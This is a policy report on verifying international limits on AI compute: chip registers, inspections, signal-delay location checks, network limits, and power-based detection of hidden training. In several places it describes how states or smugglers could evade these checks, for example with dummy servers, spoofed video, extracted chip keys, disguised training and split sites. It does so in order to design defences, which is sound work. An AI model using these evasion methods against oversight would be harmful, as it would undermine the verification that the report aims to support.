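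### The register and the chips sold before it

A register would then list each new chip's unique number, owner and location. Owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a register in under a year.

The first entries would be the least reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that companies have made 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If somebody brought those chips together, they would be enough for about 34 training runs of the size in the example.

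An inspectorate with access to sales records should be able to count chips much more accurately than researchers who rely on public sources. But the register would have to be extremely accurate. Even with the 0.2% error that the IAEA expects of enrichment plants, a count of 20.2 million chips could be off by about 40,000, which is more than the number needed in the example.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips could be missing from sales records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports a claim by a senator's office that at least eight Chinese networks have each made deals worth more than $100 million. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three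 people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the eight networks' deals would cover at least 20,000 chips, and $2 billion would buy 50,000. These are allegations and rough conversions, but they suggest that smugglers have moved enough chips for at least one run of 10^26 operations.

The figures show how badly one country can lose track of chips when the other does not cooperate. Under a mutual agreement, China would have to declare the smuggled chips too, and its authorities could probably find many of them. Owners would be more willing to come forward if the agreement promised not to punish them for how they obtained the chips.

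*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should start looking for existing chips now, because they become harder to find as more small buyers acquire them. It proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and instead offering them access over the internet to chips in large data centres. This would make chips easier to count but leave universities and small companies more dependent on a few cloud providers.

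### Checking the declared sites

Once owners had declared their chips, inspectors would visit the data centres and compare a random sample with the register. Random checks work better for chips than for uranium cylinders because a violator needs thousands of chips, while a single cylinder can hold a significant quantity. If 1,000 of the 29,000 chips at a site were missing, inspectors who checked 87 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. If 29,000 chips were missing from a worldwide register of 20.2 million, about 2,100 random checks would give the same chance, even if only a few were missing from each site.

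This works only if a check always reveals when a chip is missing. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how the defendants in the March 2026 case, who were affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, allegedly deceived inspectors by replacing servers they had shipped to China with dummies that carried copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people they meet and confirm that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it answer a challenge with the secret cryptographic key built into it, which a dummy with a copied label cannot do.

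They also propose a check that requires no visit. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send in those chips. For American export controls, the owner would send them to a nearby embassy. An international inspectorate could use its own offices instead. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Owners would lose the use of only a few chips, and inspectors could lend them replacements.

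Live video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could replace the feed with AI-generated video. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the inspector direct the camera and ask staff to do unexpected things, such as hold up a code. They rate video as moderately effective and both visits and random returns as highly effective. They rate tracing shipping documents as the least effective of their location checks, because people can forge papers or hide behind shell companies.

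Between visits, inspectors could jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves the site and point cameras at the chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. They also suggest comparing the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. If a site drew 50 MW but its declared chips needed only 40 MW, the operator would have to explain the difference. This comparison is less reliable where old and new chips share a building, because they differ in efficiency.

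### Surplus and broken chips

A country with more chips than the ceiling allowed could store the surplus under seal or destroy it. Storage would resemble the arrangement for Iran's spare centrifuges, with cameras on the chips and inspections to confirm that none had been removed. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a similar arrangement for chips whose use inspectors cannot determine. The operator would cut the power, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. Destruction is permanent, but inspectors would have to confirm each chip's identity before watching the operator destroy it.

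Broken chips need the same care. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, owners of 20.2 million chips would scrap about 91,000 a year, three times the number in the example. If owners could remove chips from the register without showing them to anyone, they could report working chips as broken and move them to a secret site. The JCPOA closed this loophole for centrifuges by having inspectors confirm each failure.

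### Location checks by signal delay

Inspectors could also check a chip's location from a distance, by timing its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the exchange takes a time t, the distance to the chip is at most

distance ≤ ½ × speed of light × t

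Light travels 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip delay therefore corresponds to a distance of up to 150 km, or about 100 km if the signal travelled entirely through fibre.

Singapore, for example, is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to travel from a landmark in Singapore to Hainan and back, and about 20 through fibre, so a chip that replied within 12 milliseconds could not be in Hainan. The method cannot give an address, because cables take detours and both the network and the chip add delays. A chip 300 km away might take 6 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it was within 900 km. Several landmarks would narrow the area down, but it would still be hard to tell which side of a border a chip was on. Northern Thailand is less than 200 km from China,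 so a landmark there could rule China out only if the reply arrived in little more than a millisecond.

An owner can easily delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away and might hide its location. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre could also speed replies up and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This could fool inspectors who estimate distance from typical internet delays, but replies still cannot travel faster than light. A greater danger is that someone could extract a chip's secret key, which would let a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in China. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand such an attack by a capable state.

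The check also works only when the chip is running and connected, so it would miss a theft from a lorry or warehouse. A chip that stopped replying would be suspicious, but at the replacement rate given above, about 250 chips would break down every day worldwide, so inspectors would have to look for groups of chips that stopped replying together.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is close to the €9.8 million a year that the IAEA needed to monitor the JCPOA. Avellar and Grunewald think such a system could be working in about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years. The two pairs considered different opponents, and a system that stops commercial smugglers may not stop a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

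### What American law and chip makers offer so far

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software that uses signal delay, and the software will reportedly work first on its Blackwell chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who supports requiring chip tracking by law. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia's industry association had called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account, and he said the company had put nothing in writing.

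The Chip Security Act would require safeguards against smuggling for advanced chips exported from the United States. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Press accounts disagree about whether it makes location tracking compulsory. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists regular on-site audits as one acceptable safeguard, so the Commerce Department could choose audits instead of tracking. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which could give owners time to move equipment. The objection seems sound, because the IAEA relies heavily on surprise when it inspects cascade halls.

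In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress still had to pass the bill. If it does, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to impose the safeguards. They would apply only to chips abroad, so China would learn nothing from them about the chips in American data centres.

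### Searching for undeclared sites

Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared data centres. The table, based mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, shows that smaller sites leave less evidence.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What a satellite would show | What a power company would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 40 MW | Several times the cooling equipment of the next row | A large, steady load, day and night |
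| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | A steady load like that of a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | A load like that of thousands of ordinary data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | A load like that of millions of mid-sized businesses |

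The satellite detection limit of about 10 MW comes from a single test. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart say that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre holds AI chips or ordinary computers.

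The 40 MW site in the example should therefore be visible, but someone would still have to recognise it as an AI data centre. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines that average 75 MW. A developer could also hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a secret data centre. A government could even avoid the public grid by using a naval reactor, since the reactors on some warships produce tens of megawatts or more.

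Customs records would be of limited help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes research that uses existing trade data to find countries that smugglers route chips through. But the main customs code for chips, 8542, covers every kind of integrated circuit, from AI processors to chips for washing machines. Officials might notice that a country with few data centres had started importing far more chips, but they could not tell from the code how many were for AI.

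Chips also become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that operations per watt increase by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, the same training run would need only about 10 MW, which is near the limit of what the satellite test detected.

A developer could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could link twenty sites of 5,000 chips to do the work of one site with 100,000, and that a 30% increase in cost would not deter it. If splitting the work required 30% more chips, the run in the example would need about 38,000, which could be spread over eight sites with fewer than 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and satellite images might not reveal any of them.

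For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) supports this approach by pointing out that linked sites work less efficiently and so need more chips in total. Splitting up the work would make each site harder to see but leave more chips missing from the register. But the paper also notes that developers are learning to combine different types of chips in one training run, so a violator could add old, unregistered chips to new ones that inspectors know about.

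Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the rest of the system. They could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner was trying to hide it. The draft treaty would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100 chips, which fit in two standard servers. No satellite or power company could find a group that small, so inspectors would have to rely on the register and on people who knew about it.

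People may be the best source for large sites too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding hidden data centres mainly through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images only as a supplement. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. A government project would be harder to expose this way, because its staff might see informing as treason.

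### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon governments could use each method. The table gives a selection, with the access that each would need.

| Method | What it could verify | Ready in | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns each chip and where it is, if owners report honestly | Under 1 year | Reports from owners |
| Counts at data centres | That the registered chips are there | Under 1 year | Inspectors inside the building |
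| Monitoring of gates | That no chips come or go unrecorded | Under 2 years | Permanent monitoring on site |
| Inspection of chip factories | That output matches the records | Under 1 year | Inspectors and cameras in the factory |
| Satellite images | That nobody is building large undeclared sites | Under 1 year | None |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | 2 to 4 years | A network connection to the chip |
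| Tamper-evident chips or packaging | That nobody has altered a chip | 1 to 5 years | Brief physical access to existing chips |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof case | Where a chip is, and possibly what it is doing | 2 to 5 years | Brief physical access to existing chips |

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of the last method as medium and of all the others as high. The methods that are ready soonest also tend to be the most intrusive, apart from satellite images and the register. They argue that governments could make up for missing technology by granting more access, and they assume strong political will. The estimates date from November 2024, but the longer ones count from when serious work begins, so the two years since then have not by themselves brought those methods closer.

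### Who would inspect

An agreement would also have to settle who carries out these checks. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, draws on 99 verification arrangements from 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body inspected in 47% of cases. Such bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

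The Uppsala group recommends a new international body, modelled institutionally on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects the chemical industry, and technically on the global network of stations that detects nuclear tests. The treaty data show what governments have usually chosen, which may not be what works best. They also weigh against a new body if the first agreement is between the United States and China alone. The closer precedent would then be the 1987 missile treaty, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

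Under the Uppsala proposal, the new body would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and any information companies volunteered. It would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to accuse another.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member can demand a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). But according to the Uppsala group, governments tend not to use such rights against a state that a great power protects. The group therefore wants automatic triggers, which would avoid this problem if the parties could agree on a threshold. If one silent chip were enough, ordinary breakdowns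 would set off hundreds of inspections a day, but a threshold of 5,000 chips at one site would let a violator take 4,000 without setting off an inspection.

Recruitment could also be difficult. The Uppsala group puts the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would need such engineers to judge what the chips were computing, though not to check serial numbers.

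In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers which parts of the IAEA's evaluation of whole states could be adapted for AI. She matches 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents and discusses three in detail. Of the three, she rates a complete list of the hardware at each data centre as the least feasible, because no authority exists that could demand one. Scher and Thiergart rate a chip register highly because they assume that governments would create such an authority, so the two ratings differ more because of politics than technology.

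Krawec's most feasible option is a public database modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day with news, scientific papers and company announcements. Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from any government or company. Epoch AI already does part of this work by estimating who owns the world's chips. A future inspectorate could compare those estimates with the first declarations.

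## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even an exact count of chips would not show what they compute, and a data centre has no material like uranium that inspectors could sample. An agreement would therefore require operators to declare what their chips compute, and inspectors would need ways to check those declarations.

Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the known chips do anything else? Are there chips the inspectors do not know about? Each question needs its own check, and a violator has to beat only one, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. A chip register addresses the last question, but the other three require evidence about what the chips are doing.

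### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to find methods that could work between rival states. Their 2025 scheme covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It has six layers, and any one of them could answer all four questions on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main strength | Main weakness |
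|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chips | Signed records of what each chip has run | The fullest view of a chip's work | Inspectors have to trust the chip |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The best versions need new network hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, plus re-runs of declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Imprecise, and re-runs need separate trusted computers |
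| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | No new technology | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | No new technology | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Spying, including intercepted messages | Works without the other side's consent | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The scheme relies on the layers failing for different reasons. If a violation has a 30% chance of escaping each of three independent layers, it has only a 2.7% chance of escaping all three. If all three relied on the same secret key inside a chip, someone who extracted the key could defeat them together, and the chance would stay at 30%. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". The layers that rely on people are the most likely to fail together, since a government that vets and watches its staff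 closely would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of the technologies either do not exist yet or have not been tested against attempts to break them. They expect states could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The remaining work includes secure chip designs, network taps, tests for falsified training records and tamper-proof cases for servers. The layers that rely on people could start soonest.

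### Security features inside the chips

A chip could record its own work. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip issue a certificate for each job, listing the code and data that went in and the model or answer that came out. The chip would sign the certificate with a secret key.

Inspectors could also measure use with counters on the chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts operations and memory use. However, engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's software. A stronger design, which has no working prototype, would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would count down an allowance of operations and stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. At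 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would add only 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors.

Whoever issued the allowances could switch off another country's computers, a power the IAEA has never had over centrifuges. Many governments would reject this. Some designers therefore propose requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve each decision.

Some chips can also protect secrets during an inspection, through a feature called Confidential Computing. Several parties supply encrypted data, and only a program they have all approved can read it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the feature to run confidential safety tests, in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the feature did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, and a large training run uses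 thousands.

The main difficulty is trusting the chips, because the other side may have designed them, made them or kept them in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues describe a poor record for chip security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a widely used Intel security module with a high certification. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's comparable technologies in 2024. Companies often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

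*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that it would be enough for tampering with a chip to leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals, even if the chip can be broken into. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on one chip, but doing so on thousands would be impractical. A hidden weakness introduced at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

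### Recording the traffic between chips

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them purely for security and fit them to existing chips. A network tap would record a random sample of the data that passes between servers, and trusted computers would check whether it matched the declared work. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, so an undeclared training run should show up in the sample.

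The operator would have to let the tap read this traffic, either by leaving it unencrypted or by sharing the key, so it would want to be sure that the tap could not be used to steal or sabotage anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design, scan the finished taps, take apart a random sample and keep the taps off the internet. Inspectors, in turn, would need the taps to be in sealed cases so that they could check that the operator had not altered them.

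To see all the traffic between individual chips, engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the network. Taps farther from the chips would be easier to install but would miss more. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor beside each chip that could save pieces of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Either approach might require millions of devices.

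### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data leaves each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still run a model, because it would only have to receive questions and send back text.

If such a group writes 100,000 words or parts of words a second, at 4 bytes each, it needs to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a model jointly with other groups, it would normally have to exchange corrections to the model's internal values with them. One full set of corrections for the trillion-value model described earlier would take up 2 terabytes, and sending it at 0.4 megabytes a second would take 58 days. On its own, the group would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations, at the 4 ×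 10^14 operations per second per chip assumed earlier.

This method exposes few secrets, since inspectors need to see only the cables and the equipment that limits the flow. They have to trust that equipment and make sure nobody adds another connection. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough.

The size of the limit matters because at 1 gigabyte a second, a figure from one American discussion of export controls, sending the same 2 terabytes would take only 33 minutes. Developers are also learning to train with much less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a project whose groups of chips exchanged results once every 38 minutes. The limit also would not stop someone from adapting a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. One isolated group could complete an adaptation requiring 1%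 of 10^26 operations in about seven and a half months.

### Recognising training by its power use

In each training step, the chip runs the model on some data, works backwards to find how each internal value should change, and then updates the values. Running a finished model involves only the first of these phases. The backward phase takes about twice as many operations as the first, and the update briefly lowers power use, so a sensor might detect training without reading any data.

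Three teams tested this in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They trained a program to distinguish training from other work. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the program. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one chip. They recorded the chip running 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work, and tested their identification program on models it had not been trained on.

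In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a program to recognize only permitted work and raise an alarm at anything else. With this approach, which Scher and Thiergart had suggested, inspectors do not have to guess how someone might disguise training.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Current in the supply cable, 10 million times a second | Current in the supply cable, 200,000 times a second |
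| Chips | Nine types, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | 23.4 hours of recordings |
| Question | Is this training? | Is this training, running a model or other work? | Is this the declared work? |
| Ordinary work | 98.2% correct, with 3.06% false alarms | 97% correct | 0.6% false alarms while generating text, 0.1% while idle |
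| Disguised training | 43% detected in the hardest case | 48% to 88% detected in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 99.9% detected |

The results are encouraging, but the last row does not show that Kimpson's method is the best. His tests left out the disguise that gave the other two teams the most trouble, and none of his disguises adapted to his detector. He also used only one small model, with 168 million internal values. Still, the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

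False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. Suppose one job in a thousand is hidden training and a program detects 98.9% of training, as Rahman and Tajdari's did on ordinary work. If the program also wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs, 100,000 jobs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 3,057 false ones. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 30,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 3,400 alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which should come from a large training run rather than random errors.

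The methods also require different kinds of trust. An operator who controls a chip's software could forge its built-in readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs protected hardware. An external sensor belongs to the inspectors, but they have to guard it. Kimpson's method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. When he mixed a small amount of training into these recordings, the monitor missed some hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. He concludes that inspectors should witness the recordings and later test the monitor with work they know is forbidden. The recordings also need to cover more than one day. In one check, recordings from a single day led to false alarms on 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

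External sensors could expose secrets, because other researchers have used similar signals to work out how a model is built. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one measurement in 256 hardly reduced their program's accuracy. The parties could therefore agree on a slower sensor, much as the operator of Georges Besse II supplies its weight readings only every ten minutes. Researchers would still have to test how much a slower one reveals.

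A single meter for a whole building would be simpler than one sensor per chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a program that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's total power use. The paper's evidence comes from simulated power data, so inspectors do not yet know how the program would perform in a real building.

### Re-running parts of a training run

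Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating pieces of it. The developer would save snapshots of the model at regular intervals and record which data it used between them. Inspectors would choose an interval at random, load the snapshot saved at its start, train on the same data and compare the result with the next snapshot. Rounding differences between computers can make the match inexact, so the parties would have to agree on how large a difference to allow.

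Inspectors also need to know that the developer has not rewritten the records. In one proposal, the chip's software would calculate a hash of each snapshot and send it to a server that inspectors trust. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. Sending it would serve the same purpose as the electronic mailbox at an enrichment plant, where an operator cannot withdraw an entry.

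Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 chips over 96 days and saves a snapshot every 14 minutes. That gives about 10,000 intervals of 10^22 operations each. If the developer used the chips for something else 1% of the time, it would have to invent the records for 100 intervals. For a 95% chance of choosing at least one of them, the IAEA's sampling formula gives

n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) ≈ 295

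The table assumes that a re-run always exposes an invented interval, and that inspectors have 1,000 chips as fast as the developer's.

| Share of the run invented | Operations hidden | Intervals to re-run | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^25 | 30 | 9 days |
| 1% | 10^24 | 295 | 85 days |
| 0.1% | 10^23 | 2,589 | 2 years |

With a thirtieth of the developer's chips, inspectors could therefore detect a diversion of 1% in less time than the original run took. Smaller diversions would quickly take too much computing to find. The developer would also need a lot of storage, since 10,000 snapshots of 2 terabytes each would fill 20,000 terabytes.

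The assumption that re-runs always expose invented work is the weakest part of the calculation. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might produce convincing records for training it never did, and researchers have not finished developing tests to detect such records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the method among those that still need research.

### How much work a power meter could miss

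A successful re-run shows that the declared work took place, but the chips could also have done something else. To check this, inspectors could compare the energy a data centre used with the energy its declared work should have needed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit within the uncertainty. If the chips have enough spare time, the most an operator could hide is

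(declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Overhead energy includes the energy used for cooling and by idle chips. The energy per operation depends on factors the operator controls, such as voltage and number format. Suppose inspectors know only that a declared operation takes between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy, and that a hidden one takes at least 1.0. The operator could then hide up to 30% as much work as it declared, even if inspectors knew the overhead exactly. If inspectors could narrow the range to 1.00 to 1.03, the operator could hide at most 3%.

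Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. They express hidden work as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. With a perfect power meter and no other information, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because chips process some formats faster than others. The limit fell to 0.059 in the most favourable case, in which inspectors could re-run the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions, among other things.

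Even 0.059 of the rated capacity of 30,000 chips, at 10^15 operations a second each, is about 1.5 × 10^25 operations over 96 days. The European Union's AI law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The IAEA's 0.2% standard for measurements at enrichment plants is about thirty times tighter than 0.059. A power meter could help expose a large diversion, but it could not verify a tight limit on its own.

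### A computer that answers only yes or no

To re-run training, inspectors would need the developer's model, code and data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that similar concerns about proprietary information led the United States to reject a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons.

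One proposed answer is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides secure. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors provide the chips and protect them from tampering, so they can trust the results. The developer controls the room and everything that leaves it, blocking radio signals, checking departing staff for storage devices and letting out only an agreed message, such as "pass" or "fail".

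The message is too short for a dishonest inspector to smuggle out a useful part of the model through it alone. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, while the model in the example takes up 2 trillion bytes.

OLEM, the enrichment monitor at Natanz, also sends out a small result from a sealed device. But it never handles centrifuge designs, so someone who broke into it would learn little beyond the pressure, temperature and enrichment of the gas. A trusted cluster would hold the developer's most important secrets, and a single security failure could expose them all. Another difference is that OLEM measures a physical quantity, whereas the reliability of a cluster's "pass" depends on the program that produced it. The developer will want to read that program in advance to check that it leaks nothing, and may learn from it how to cheat.

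Nuclear inspectors also bring their own instruments into plants they don't own, but those instruments are much simpler than an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues still list building mutually trusted clusters as an unsolved problem.

### Staff, whistleblowers and resident inspectors

The people who run the chips usually know what the chips are doing, and could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies credited on their models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With a team of 20, it would be 18%.

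To make staff more likely to report violations, Baker and colleagues suggest letting them see some of their employer's declarations, since they could not otherwise recognise a false one. Staff should also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that the employer cannot easily block contact. An agreement could add anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Interviews might expose violations that nobody intends to report, because people who lie together have to keep their accounts consistent. Both staff reports and interviews could reveal trade secrets, so the parties would limit the questions to an agreed list.

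This approach has some historical support. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspections, but defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret programme. Other programmes may have stayed secret because everyone involved kept quiet, and nobody knows how many. AI companies may also need fewer people as their models take over more of the work, leaving fewer who could report a violation. Scher and Thiergart suggest building models that refuse to help break an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current models with a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

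Resident inspectors could support most of the technical methods. The 1987 missile treaty and START I, an American–Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons, both provided for them at certain sites. In a data centre, they could guard sensors and network limits, witness Kimpson's recordings of permitted work and be available to staff who wanted to talk, but they could not tell by looking what the chips were computing. Their cost may also be hard to sustain. The later New START treaty dropped permanent monitoring at missile factories and relied more on periodic visits.

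### Which hardware methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods by how far engineers have developed them. Seven monitor chips, six verify claims about them and seven enforce rules. The table shows the methods most relevant to checking how chips are used. Some appear twice because different versions have different ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Methods |
|---|---|---|
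| Deployable now | A working prototype or product exists | On-site inspections, cloud companies' usage records, rough power monitoring, recognising training when the operator cooperates |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognising disguised training, power monitoring specific to AI, external limits on links between chips |
| Needs research | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, certificates for declared work, re-running training, secure processors beside the chips |
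| Speculative | Only a concept | Network limits built into chips, a requirement that several governments approve a training run before it starts |

The methods that a treaty would need most are among the least developed. For counting operations on the chip, the paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years until enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor would take under two years. Their estimate is shorter partly because engineers would fit the processor to existing chips and partly because it covers only design and testing.

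The ratings date from April 2026 and are based on published work. The paper reported that nobody had yet systematically tested whether programs could recognise disguised training, or published false alarm rates for detecting training by its power use. The later experiments have begun to fill both gaps, but they used at most eight chips at once, so they give little reason to raise the ratings for a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

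### When training and running a model look alike

Some critics argue that training a model and running one are becoming too hard to tell apart for an agreement to rely on the distinction. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which a limit on training would not cover. Training also increasingly involves running the model. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from scores on them, so the chips may spend much of their time doing the same work they would do in a commercial service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and running models could become harder to separate as their methods converge.

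The experiments give this argument some support. Rahman and Tajdari had their lowest detection rate for the disguise closest to ordinary use of a model, and so did Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson's monitor detected all the training that ran alongside permitted work, but the hardest case only just exceeded the alarm threshold.

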